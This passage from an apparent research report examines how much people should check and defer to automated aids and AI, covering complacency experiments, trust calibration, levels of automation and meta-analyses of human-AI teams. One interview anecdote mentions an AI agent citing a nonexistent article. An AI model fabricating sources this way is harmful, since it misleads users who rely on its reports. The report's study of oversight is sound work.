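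The benchmark also ignores the effort of checking. Nobody can open more than 100 percent of the necessary readings, so on this measure an operator can be complacent or eutactic but never sceptical. A person who sensibly skips checks that take more effort than they are worth will look complacent. People did check less when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6 percent of the check when two readings were enough, and 91.1 percent when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible faults apart.

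Incomplete or inattentive checking reduced accuracy modestly in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues. People with an aid correctly diagnosed close to 100 percent of the first 18 faults, when the aid was right, and 57 percent of them correctly diagnosed the last fault, when the aid was wrong. People without an aid averaged about 91 percent on the first 18, and 13 of 14 diagnosed the last one correctly. Over all 19 faults, accuracy was about 98 percent with the aid and 91 percent without it. If the aided group had done as well as the unaided group on the last fault, their overall accuracy would have been slightly less than 2 points higher.

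### What makes people check more

A single wrong diagnosis from an automated aid changed people's behaviour more than a long run of correct ones. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, half the participants saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. When it failed again at the end, 2 of these 44 people accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. Those who saw the early failure regained their trust in the aid after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they continued to check it thoroughly afterwards.

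The good experiences had no such effect on checking. Six of the 44 people who had just seen 5 correct diagnoses accepted the wrong one, and so did 5 of the 44 who had seen 20. The share of readings people opened did not fall significantly over two hours either. These results give little support to the loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model in which uneventful experience makes people less attentive. They don't refute it, because 20 correct diagnoses in two hours are far fewer than the thousands of correct outputs a radiologist might see in a year.

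People also learned from failures to distrust only the part of the system that had failed. During training, Bahner and colleagues exposed half their participants to two faults that set off no alarm from the aid. These participants later opened about 19 readings a minute while all seemed well, compared with 14 in the group that had only heard that failures were possible. At the first missing alarm in the main test, 18 percent of them missed the fault, compared with 80 percent of the others. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly and accepted the wrong one just as often. An operator can therefore be close to eutactic, or checking about the right amount, when watching for missed alarms, yet complacent about the aid's diagnoses. A single measure of checking would hide this difference.

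### Looking without noticing

People can open a reading without taking it in. Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each person had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, then asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 people who accepted it, 6 had skipped some of the evidence. The other 5 had opened everything, but 4 of them could not report it correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low, and one could not recall how two critical readings compared. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and that person could give no clear reason for accepting its diagnosis.

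Among the 77 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only 4 failed to recall all the readings they had checked. The contrast suggests that some people checked readings without paying attention to them. But it is based on four people, and some of it might be due to memory, since someone who had just accepted a diagnosis could have reconstructed the readings to fit it, much as Mosier's pilots remembered signs of a fire that had never appeared.

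The timing data from the experiment by Manzey and colleagues support the same conclusion. While the aid was right, people who later caught its mistake spent as long on each reading as people who later missed it. When the aid was wrong, only those who caught the mistake slowed down, even though both groups opened a similar share of the necessary readings. They probably slowed down because they had noticed the contradiction, so forcing everyone to look for longer might achieve little.

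Manzey and colleagues note that Duley and colleagues reported a similar effect in 1997. Duley's team superimposed an automated display on one that people already had to watch for another task. People were then looking in the right place, but they still monitored the automation poorly. Eye-tracking and click counts can therefore overstate how much useful checking people do, and a calculation of accuracy needs separate terms for how many outputs people check and how often they notice a mistake.

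### When checking everything lowers accuracy

AI advice usually arrives as separate outputs, so the amount of checking can be a share of outputs instead of a number of looks per minute. Consider a yes-or-no task in which a person accepts every unchecked output. Let q be the AI's error rate and v the share of outputs the person checks. When checking, the person catches a share d of the wrong outputs, which is the detection rate, and overrides a share f of the correct ones, which is the wrongful-override rate. Then

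accuracy = (1 − q) + v[qd − (1 − q)f]

The term 1 − q is the accuracy of accepting all of the system's answers. Inside the brackets, qd is the share of answers that checking changes from wrong to right, and (1 − q)f is the share it changes from right to wrong.

Suppose a radiologist catches 60 percent of the AI's mistakes when checking and wrongly overrides 2 percent of its correct answers. In 1,000 scans, an AI with a 5 percent error rate makes 50 mistakes. If the radiologist checks every scan, she corrects 30 of those mistakes and wrongly overrides 19 correct answers, so accuracy rises from 95 percent to 96.1 percent. An AI with a 2 percent error rate makes only 20 mistakes. The same radiologist corrects 12 of them and wrongly overrides about 20 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 98 percent to about 97.2 percent.

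Checking everything pays only if the AI's error rate is above

f/(d + f)

which is about 3.2 percent for this radiologist. Above that rate, each additional check improves accuracy on average, so the best policy is to check every scan. Below it, each one reduces accuracy, so the best policy is to check none. The formula is a straight line in v, and a straight line has no peak in the middle.

When an AI makes few errors, checking it lowers accuracy only if people override too many right answers. A radiologist could check every scan but require stronger evidence before overriding the AI. If the evidence of error in right and wrong outputs follows the bell curves of equal width used in signal detection theory, the best this radiologist could do with the more accurate AI is to catch about 6 of its 20 mistakes and spoil about 2 right answers. Accuracy would then be about 98.4 percent, higher than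 with no checking. As an AI improves, people can keep checking it safely if they learn to override it less readily, but they will eventually lower accuracy if they keep their old standard of evidence.

How often people wrongly override automation varies greatly between tasks. Wrongful overrides must have been rare in AutoCAMS, because people with an aid got nearly every fault right when the aid diagnosed it correctly. Complete checking could therefore only improve their accuracy, which makes it a reasonable benchmark if we ignore the time it takes. In a separate study of time pressure, also titled *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, people and automation together mostly did worse than the automation alone, as happens in a yes-or-no task when most overrides are wrong.

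### What would put the best amount in the middle

Accuracy can peak at partial checking if people check the riskiest outputs first. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 scans are difficult and that the AI is wrong on 15 percent of them and 2.5 percent of the other 800, so its overall error rate is still 5 percent. If the radiologist checks only the difficult scans, with the same d and f as before, she corrects 18 mistakes and introduces between 3 and 4 new ones, for an accuracy of about 96.5 percent. The best amount of checking is therefore 20 percent, because checking the easy scans as well corrects 12 more mistakes but introduces between 15 and 16, which brings accuracy back down to 96.1 percent.

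The order of checking matters as much as the amount. If a radiologist started with the easy scans, accuracy would fall from 95 percent to about 94.6 percent after all 800 of them were checked, and would rise to 96.1 percent only after the difficult ones were checked too. To check the right scans first, people need some sign of where the AI is likely to be wrong. If it makes its worst mistakes on scans that look easy, people who start with the ones that look difficult will check the wrong scans first.

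Accuracy can also peak at a moderate amount of checking if people check less well as they check more. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe and Tyndall, 2025) argues that perfect vigilance is fundamentally impossible for people. Suppose the radiologist would catch 80 percent of mistakes when checking very few scans but only 30 percent when checking all of them, with a steady decline in between. With an AI error rate of 5 percent and the same 2 percent of wrongful overrides, accuracy peaks at about 95.4 percent when the radiologist checks 42 percent of the scans. Checking all of them gives 94.6 percent, compared with 95 percent for checking none.

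This example assumes that the number of checks tires people. If attention instead declines with hours at work, a radiologist who checks fewer scans but works just as long may gain nothing, and shorter sessions would be the better remedy. AutoCAMS participants kept opening nearly all the necessary readings throughout three 40-minute blocks, but the experiment did not directly measure whether they would have caught a wrong diagnosis more often at the start.

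Finally, checking takes time from other tasks. If each check did the same harm to other work, the harm would change the slope of the straight line but not create a peak. For a peak, later checks must do more harm than earlier ones, as happens when the first checks use idle time and later ones displace valuable work. In the original example, checking half of the 1,000 scans yields 5.5 more right answers and checking all of them yields 11. If the second half of the checking takes time from other patients and causes 8 errors there, checking everything yields a net gain of only 3, which is worse than checking half. A researcher who scored only the AI-assisted scans would not see this peak.

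The results for the most automated version of the aid in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggest this trade-off. Its users spent less time verifying diagnoses than users of the least automated version, and they more often skipped the laborious steps in complex checks. They also did better at recording carbon dioxide on time. Five of the 14 accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 6 and 7 of the 14 in the other two aided groups, a difference well within chance. But this version also carried out the repairs once the user approved them, so its users may have done better at the recording task because of that help rather than because they checked less.

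## Do trust calibration and supervisory control research favour a middle level?

Research on trust in automation explains why people lose accuracy when they refuse a machine's help, which the theory of complacency does not explain. But this research recommends matching trust to what a system can do, which means high trust in a very reliable system. A middle level of trust is best only when the system is moderately reliable, or when it is good at some things and bad at others and its users can tell which.

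### Misuse, disuse and false alarms

In *Humans and automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting or underusing it "disuse", and researchers still use both terms. Misuse can lead people to monitor automation badly or make biased decisions. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

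According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers ignore how rare the event is when they set an alarm's sensitivity. Suppose 10 of 2,000 scans show cancer, and a program marks 90 percent of the cancers and 10 percent of the healthy scans. It will mark 9 cancers and 199 healthy scans, so only about 4 percent of its marks are correct. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same point about cars, where even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly go off when no collision is coming.

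People who hear many false alarms may start to ignore all alarms, which *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* calls the cry-wolf effect. In the example, a radiologist who dismissed every mark would be right to dismiss 96 percent of them, but she would miss any of the 9 marked cancers that she could not find alone. Those misses would be at most 9 mistakes in 2,000 scans, so disuse can do serious harm while barely reducing accuracy.

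In 2001, Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (carrying on as normal when it doesn't). Reliance has this narrower meaning only in discussions of alarms. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors. False alarms give people a reason to comply less, and events the alarm misses give them a reason to rely less.

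Overall adherence can hide this difference. If the radiologist orders further tests on 58 of the 208 marked scans and on none of the others, she agrees with the program on 92.5 percent of all scans. The program is right on 90 percent, so her adherence looks well matched to its accuracy. But she complies with only 28 percent of its marks and relies on it for every unmarked scan, including the one with a cancer it missed. She may be complying too little and relying too much, and raising or lowering her overall adherence would not fix both.

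### Trust, self-confidence and manual control

Disuse also occurs with machines that have no alarms. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. The operators could leave each controller on or do its job by hand. The researchers introduced faults and asked operators how much they trusted the controllers and how confident they were in their ability to control the plant manually.

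*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four of these experiments. In one, a statistical model based on trust and self-confidence accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variation in how much operators used the controllers. The model also allowed for each operator's bias, so these figures don't show how much trust alone contributed. In another, operators more often monitored the controllers they distrusted. Distrust can therefore lead people to check a machine more, which may help, or to stop using it, which hurts if the machine is better than they are.

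Operators with low trust and high self-confidence tended to take manual control, and those with low self-confidence tended to leave the automation on. This resembles Almog's model, in which a worker compares the AI's accuracy with their own chance of being right. So someone who overrates themselves can reject a good system without underrating it. Lee and See cite a 1993 study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

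Trust did not change all at once. A fault reduced it most at first, and the remaining effect faded over several trials. A simple rule with this property is

new trust = old trust + k × (observed performance − old trust)

where k, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly trust adjusts. The rule works only if the operator observes the performance. In a plant like this one, an operator who has switched to manual control can't see how well the automatic controller would have done. Lee and See suggest this may be one reason why trust did not fully recover after the automation improved.

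A small difference in initial trust can therefore determine whether an operator ends up using automation all the time or never. For example, two operators might each expect to succeed 70 percent of the time by hand, while the controller succeeds 95 percent of the time and k is 0.2. The first operator initially expects the controller to succeed 72 percent of the time, so she uses it, and after ten trials her estimate has risen to about 93 percent. The second starts at 68 percent, so he works by hand, learns nothing about the controller and keeps the same estimate.

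Lee and Moray found that feedback of this kind could lead people to adopt either fully automatic or fully manual control. If half the operators in a plant use fully automatic control and the other half use fully manual control, average use of the automation is 50 percent, and a researcher who looked only at group averages could mistake this for moderate use.

The trap is weaker when people can see an AI's advice without following it. A radiologist who rarely follows the AI's answers can still discover that she should have, but only if she reads them and later learns the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy.

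### What well-calibrated trust looks like

Lee and See describe three ways in which trust can fit a system well or badly, one of which is calibration. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe ideal calibration as trust that exactly matches what the system can do. On a graph of trust against capability, this ideal is a diagonal line, with overtrust above it and distrust below.

Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Someone who trusts an AI that is right 60 percent of the time about as much as one that is right 99 percent of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust distinguishes between a system's parts, which Lee and See call functional specificity, or between one moment and another. Operators in the pasteurisation plant had good functional specificity because a fault in one controller did not reduce their trust in similar controllers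 that worked independently.

The right level of trust depends on how accurate the AI is. Moderate trust suits an AI that is right about 70 percent of the time, but it would be too low for one that is right 99 percent of the time. Even with the less accurate AI, moderate trust need not mean accepting a moderate share of its answers, because someone who can't spot its mistakes may still do best to accept every answer.

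Specificity is a better argument for a middle level of following the AI. Suppose a radiologist reads 500 scans for fractures and 500 for lung nodules, and is right on 85 percent of each. The AI is right on 99 percent of the fracture scans but only 70 percent of the nodule scans.

| Policy | Right on fractures | Right on nodules | Total out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use own answers throughout | 425 | 425 | 850 |
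| Use the AI's answers throughout | 495 | 350 | 845 |
| Use the AI's answers for fractures only | 495 | 425 | 920 |

The best policy here is to use the AI's answers on half of the scans. This works because the radiologist can see which kind of scan she is reading. If the AI were instead weak on images from one brand of scanner, and nothing on the images identified the brand, using its answers on a random half of the scans would get about 848 right. The middle level would also stop being best if the AI improved to 95 percent accuracy on the nodule scans, because using its answers on every scan would then get 970 right.

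Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, found that people accepted more wrong AI advice when their trust was high and rejected more correct advice when it was low. Doctors each diagnosed 30 written cases with a simulated AI, and laypeople answered 30 science questions. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When the doctors disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8 percent if it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise.

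These results may favour moderate trust because the AI was only moderately accurate. It was right on 71 percent of the problems, and the doctors were right on 74 percent without it. High trust in an AI that was right 99 percent of the time would have led to very few errors. Srinivasan and Thomason also compared error rates, not overall accuracy, across levels of trust. They did not assign trust at random, so the people with very low or very high trust may have differed in other ways.

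Their later experiments come closer to testing whether trust causes the errors. When trust was low, they showed an explanation supporting the AI's answer, and people rejected correct answers 13 to 31 percent less often. When trust was high, they showed reasons why the answer might be wrong, and people accepted wrong answers 10 to 23 percent less often. Explanations that appeared regardless of trust helped less, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

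This gives some support to the theory that miscalibrated trust causes both kinds of loss. But a ten-second pause before the final answer also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, without telling people anything new about the AI. The pause probably worked by making people think for longer, so inattention may explain part of the over-reliance. A ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce under-reliance when trust was low.

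### Do people overreact to an AI's mistakes?

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported "algorithm appreciation", a preference for advice from algorithms over people. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, reconciles the two by noting that appreciation occurs when people have not seen the algorithm err.

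It is reasonable to trust a system less after seeing it fail, especially if it is new, but it is a mistake to abandon it when it is still better than the alternative. A radiologist who is right on 85 percent of scans would lose accuracy by giving up on an AI that is right on 90 percent, even after a memorable failure.

Experiments on supervisory control suggest why people might do this. Lee and See report that trust depends heavily on a system's worst behaviour, and that a small fault with unpredictable effects can damage trust more than a large but constant one. For example, people can easily correct for a thermometer that always reads two degrees high, but not for a more accurate one that is occasionally half a degree off in either direction. People who expect automation to be perfect may also stop using it when they discover that it isn't.

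Later studies found that people often relied too little on automated advice, and not only because they had seen it make mistakes. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people made yes-or-no judgements with an aid whose d′, a measure of how well it could tell signals from noise, was 3. If signals appeared on half the trials, an unbiased aid with that d′ would be right about 93 percent of the time. People using the aid still performed poorly, and they combined its judgements with their own much less efficiently than two people combine theirs. Berger and colleagues also found that people often rejected correct advice, and the freelancers in Almog's study did so partly to protect their reputations.

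Other studies found no lasting aversion. An early failure in the spacecraft simulation made people check the aid more without lowering their trust for long, which is close to ideal. Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments readily followed wrong advice, perhaps because they couldn't tell it was wrong. Aversion after visible mistakes is therefore one reason people lose accuracy by relying on AI too little, but it is not a general attitude to AI.

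### When an aid is too unreliable to help

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated that diagnostic aids stop helping people when the aids are less than about 70 percent reliable. In a 2021 talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens put the threshold at 75 percent. He added that air traffic controllers detect conflicts between aircraft better with aids that are 70 to 80 percent reliable than with no aids.

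The estimate concerns how reliable the aid is, not how often people should follow it. It also reflects how people actually use poor aids. Someone who used a poor aid perfectly would never do worse with it, because they could ignore it. If an aid harms performance, people must therefore be giving it more weight than it deserves, or it must be taking up their time and attention.

The threshold probably varies from person to person. Suppose an aid is right 65 percent of the time in a yes-or-no task, and people switch to its answer in a random half of the cases where they disagree with it. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time alone will fall to 72.5 percent, while someone who is right 55 percent of the time will rise to 60 percent. A hospital that required its aids to be at least 70 percent accurate could therefore still make its best radiologists less accurate.

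Trust doesn't change sharply at 70 percent either. In some of the experiments Lee and See reviewed, trust fell quickly once reliability dropped below a certain level, but estimates of that level ranged from 60 to 90 percent. Lee and See conclude that no single level of reliability leads to disuse, because trust also depends on when failures happen, how serious their consequences are and what people expected.

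### The case for intermediate automation

The middle level could instead refer to how much of a job engineers choose to automate, which can range from displaying information to making decisions and carrying them out. In one of Wickens's examples, a collision-avoidance system could show a pilot all nearby aircraft, show only the most threatening one, suggest "climb or turn left", or order a climb.

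Mica Endsley and David Kaber argued for intermediate levels of automation because they expected people who still do part of a job to understand what is happening and be better able to take over. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris reported evidence that intermediate levels best preserved people's awareness of the situation and their ability to return to manual work. Endsley and Kaber's experiment, published in 1999, gave more complicated results.

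*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) offers some support for a middle level of automation. It compared manual control of a simulated weapons task with partial and full automation. In the partial version, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots made smaller tracking errors with either level of automation than with manual control, and they responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation.

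Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the idea more broadly in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated. More automation was associated with better routine performance (average rank correlation of 0.51) but worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over (average of −0.34).

The meta-analysis found a trade-off between benefit and harm, with no level that was best in every case. Harm was most likely when automation chose actions instead of only analysing information. This suggests that automation that helps people understand a situation but leaves the choice to them can bring some of the benefit with little of the harm.

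One of Wickens's experiments found this pattern with a simulated robotic arm. Participants steered the arm manually, with an orange line showing the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After several hours of practice and six trials in which the automation worked perfectly, it gave the wrong coordinates on the seventh, and the line led the arm into a table. Participants performed best with the autopilot when the line was correct and worst with it when the line was wrong. The line alone helped less when it was correct but did little harm when it was wrong.

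Whether the middle option is best overall depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose the success rates for three designs are as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| Design | Normal operation | During a failure | Overall, 1% failures | Overall, 10% failures | Overall, 30% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 80% | 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Information support | 90% | 78% | 89.9% | 88.8% | 86.4% |
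| Full automation | 97% | 40% | 96.4% | 91.3% | 79.9% |

Full automation gives the best overall results until failures reach about 16 percent of cases, above which information support is better. If an unsuccessful outcome during a failure does 20 times as much harm as one in normal operation, full automation is better only when fewer than about 0.9 percent of cases involve failures. The best level of automation therefore rises with the system's reliability and falls with the harm its failures can do, just as the best level of trust depends on how capable the system is.

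Better displays can also limit the drop in performance when a highly automated aid fails. In another experiment that Wickens describes, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a period of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have caused a conflict with another aircraft. Performance fell sharply, but much less among the half of participants who had a display of the aircraft's altitudes. Both halves used the same highly automated aid, so lowering the level of automation was not the only way to prepare them for its failure.

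Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such experiments to predict performance in complex workplaces, where a system's behaviour may be fundamentally unpredictable. Their doubts apply equally to recommending intermediate automation and recommending full automation. Even if experiments reliably favoured intermediate automation, we could infer little from them about how often people should follow advice. For example, a pilot whose display shows only the most threatening aircraft may do best by always trusting it.

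### How feedback pushes people away from the middle

Experience may not lead people to the right level of reliance, whatever that level is, because what they learn about automation depends on how they use it. In the pasteurisation plant, people could get stuck on manual control because they learned about the automation mainly by using it. Biswas models the opposite problem, in which people who accept an AI's answers without checking them learn little about its mistakes.

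The model simulates 400 people who each face 100 tasks. On every task, a person can work alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check it. Checking takes effort but reveals how good the answer was. Accepting an answer unchecked gives a weaker and overly favourable impression of it. People then update their estimate of the AI's quality and choose again.

Biswas then lets people see how many of their colleagues accept answers unchecked, which makes doing the same more attractive. When the AI is poor and the tasks are hard, the share of tasks on which people check the AI falls from 29 percent to 0.2 percent as this influence grows. The average loss from accepting flawed answers rises from 0.30 to 0.52, on a scale where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. People therefore rely on the AI more, although neither the AI nor anyone's ability has changed.

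The direction of this result follows almost automatically from Biswas's assumption that unchecked use is more attractive when it is common. Its size depends on numbers that Biswas chose without fitting them to data. The model is more useful for comparing remedies. Reducing the effort of checking raised the share of tasks checked only from 4 to 12 percent, whereas letting people see their colleagues check raised it to nearly 100 percent when this influence was strong enough. Total losses, including the effort of checking, fell by about two-thirds. Near-universal checking was the best outcome among the remedies tested because the AI was poor and the tasks were hard.

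The model produces much less under-reliance. In only 1 to 6 percent of tasks, depending on the AI's quality and the tasks' difficulty, people worked alone when the AI would have done better. This may be partly because the simulated people can check the AI at any time, whereas a plant operator has to hand over control to find out what the automation can do. Office staff who see each other use a chatbot without checking it may therefore come to over-rely on it, while staff who stop opening it after a few early failures may continue to avoid it.

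## What happens to the peak when AI is more accurate than its overseers?

When an AI is right more often than its overseers, giving them the final say tends to make decisions less accurate than the AI's own. We would expect this from the earlier arithmetic, because the best level of adherence approaches 100 percent as an AI improves, and most people override it more often than is best for accuracy. People can still raise accuracy above the AI's if they decide only the cases where its confidence is low, but this gain shrinks as the AI improves.

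### People with AI against AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

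The researchers compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The pair outperformed both of its members when people were the better judges (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better judge (g = −0.54).

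Some of these experiments used the same procedure, and an AI with the same accuracy, for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Always following the AI would have given 73 percent accuracy on both tasks, slightly better for the reviews and much worse for the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who outperform the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it.

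The meta-analysis shows that people would often have done better by deferring completely, but it doesn't show that complete deference was the best they could do. Someone who wrongly overrides an AI ten times and rightly overrides it six times gets four fewer answers right than the AI alone. If they felt surest about the six correct overrides, they would have beaten the AI by making only those. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the human-AI pair, because it uses whichever of two measured scores is higher, and the higher score tends to have been helped by luck.

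Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). Almost none of the studies were in the earlier analysis, so the shortfall isn't limited to older systems.

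The second figure is less certain than the size of the project suggests. It comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. It also mixes accuracy with speed and creative quality, so it isn't an estimate of lost accuracy. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

Pairs did better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Those experiments may have differed in other ways too, but the result fits the earlier arithmetic, in which people gain most by concentrating on the cases where they have an advantage.

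### Would doctors make a better AI worse?

In August 2026, the former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors using AI. *Medical Economics* quotes their claim that people who step in to correct errors are "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

The most direct evidence is a comparison in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent for diagnostic reasoning and physicians using it had 76 percent, according to a synopsis, epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). The physicians may have rejected correct diagnoses, which would be a problem of adherence, but they may instead have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions and never seen its best answers.

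Two of the article's other comparisons are more dramatic but less relevant. They compare AI with doctors rather than with doctors using AI, so they don't measure how much a doctor would raise or lower the AI's accuracy. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while internists did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of those cases. In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment in 90 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent for primary care physicians.

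Nearly all the data come from written or simulated cases, where someone has already selected the relevant facts or scripted the patient. epocrates reports that one of the four authors runs an AI clinic company and another has invested in it and in OpenAI. But most of the studies used outdated models, so they may understate what AI can do alone.

Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. Their argument is therefore weakest for the radiologists in this report's examples and stronger where the AI is clearly more accurate. In the four clinical datasets where Campagner and colleagues found the AI to be more accurate, clinicians who kept their own answers despite its contrary advice were right less than half the time.

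### Does better AI make people try less?

People might also do worse with a better AI because they stop making an effort. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could score the recruiters' decisions against the applicants' math results.

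He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three systems, which were right always, about 85 percent of the time or about 75 percent of the time. Recruiters knew how accurate their system was. They judged 4 applications without AI and 8 with it, learning after each whether they had been right, and then 32 more without feedback. Only the last 32 counted in the main analysis, which left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

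Recruiters had to click a button to see an applicant's education or experience, so Dell'Acqua could measure checking directly. Recruiters whose AI was 75 percent accurate spent longer on each application, clicked more and followed the AI less often than those whose AI was 85 percent accurate. The difference in time was clearer than the difference in clicks.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates the following figures from Dell'Acqua's regression results:

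| Recruiters' AI | Recruiters' accuracy | Accuracy if they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | |
| Right about 75% of the time | 75.4% | about 75% |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74.4% | about 85% |

The one-point difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant. The group with the weaker AI did significantly better only on a ten-point scale that also factored in recruiters' confidence in each decision.

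The recruiters with the better AI checked less, but they still didn't follow it enough. For every 100 applications, they overrode about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones, so accepting every recommendation would have made them about 11 percentage points more accurate. Collins concludes that a simple prediction task like this doesn't need recruiters.

Dell'Acqua also estimates that when recruiters followed the better AI more often, this reduced their accuracy. But he estimated this by comparing the two AI groups, which differed in advice quality and effort as well as in adherence. Always following the better AI would have made recruiters about 85 percent accurate, so the estimate can't mean that they were already past the level of reliance where accuracy peaks.

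His formal model shows how better AI could lower accuracy in principle. A recruiter can either accept the AI's answer or make an effort that always reveals the right one. Suppose the effort is worth making only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 15 percentage points. When the AI is right 80 percent of the time, the recruiter makes the effort and is always right. If the AI improves to 90 percent, the effort would add only 10 points, so the recruiter accepts the AI's answers and accuracy falls to 90 percent. Accuracy then rises again as the AI approaches perfection.

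This result depends on how much checking improves the recruiter's accuracy. If checking made the recruiter only 85 percent accurate, it would not be worth the effort even with the weaker AI. The recruiter would accept both systems' answers, so switching to the better one would raise accuracy from 80 to 90 percent. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that perfect checking is a simplification, and his recruiters were right only about 72 percent of the time without AI.

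Collins also points out that recruiters read different descriptions of the two systems. The better AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have influenced recruiters more than the percentages did. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would recur in a new experiment, but thinks the differences in time and effort are more likely to.

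People may deliberately reduce their effort. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who used AI agents said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. One recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". This resembles the second feedback loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model, in which discovering a failure makes people more attentive.

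### Giving people only the cases where they do better

If people are less accurate than an AI on most cases but more accurate on some, they could decide only the cases where they do better. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) develops a method for finding those cases and tests it on fact-checking.

The method starts with an AI that gives the probability that each statement is true. The researchers calibrate these probabilities to match how often the statements are true. They then show the probabilities to people and record how often people are right at each level. The resulting curve, V(x), is people's accuracy when the AI's probability is x.

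Next, they compare the curve with the AI's own accuracy. An AI that gives a statement a 70 percent chance of being true would call it true and be right 70 percent of the time. If the probability were 20 percent, it would call the statement false and be right 80 percent of the time. In general, its accuracy is the larger of x and 1 − x. The AI should decide alone wherever this is higher than V(x), and people should decide the rest.

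For the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, with probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of a larger prize. Overall, they were right 73.5 percent of the time and the AI 73.3 percent, but the averages hid large differences:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI's accuracy | People's accuracy with the AI's help |
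|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when its probability was between 33 and 69 percent, and worse outside that range. In a second stage, new participants judged statements under five policies, four of which appear here alongside the AI's score:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI | 68.9% |
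| People decide everything, with the AI's probabilities | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | about 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its help | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probabilities | 74.9% |

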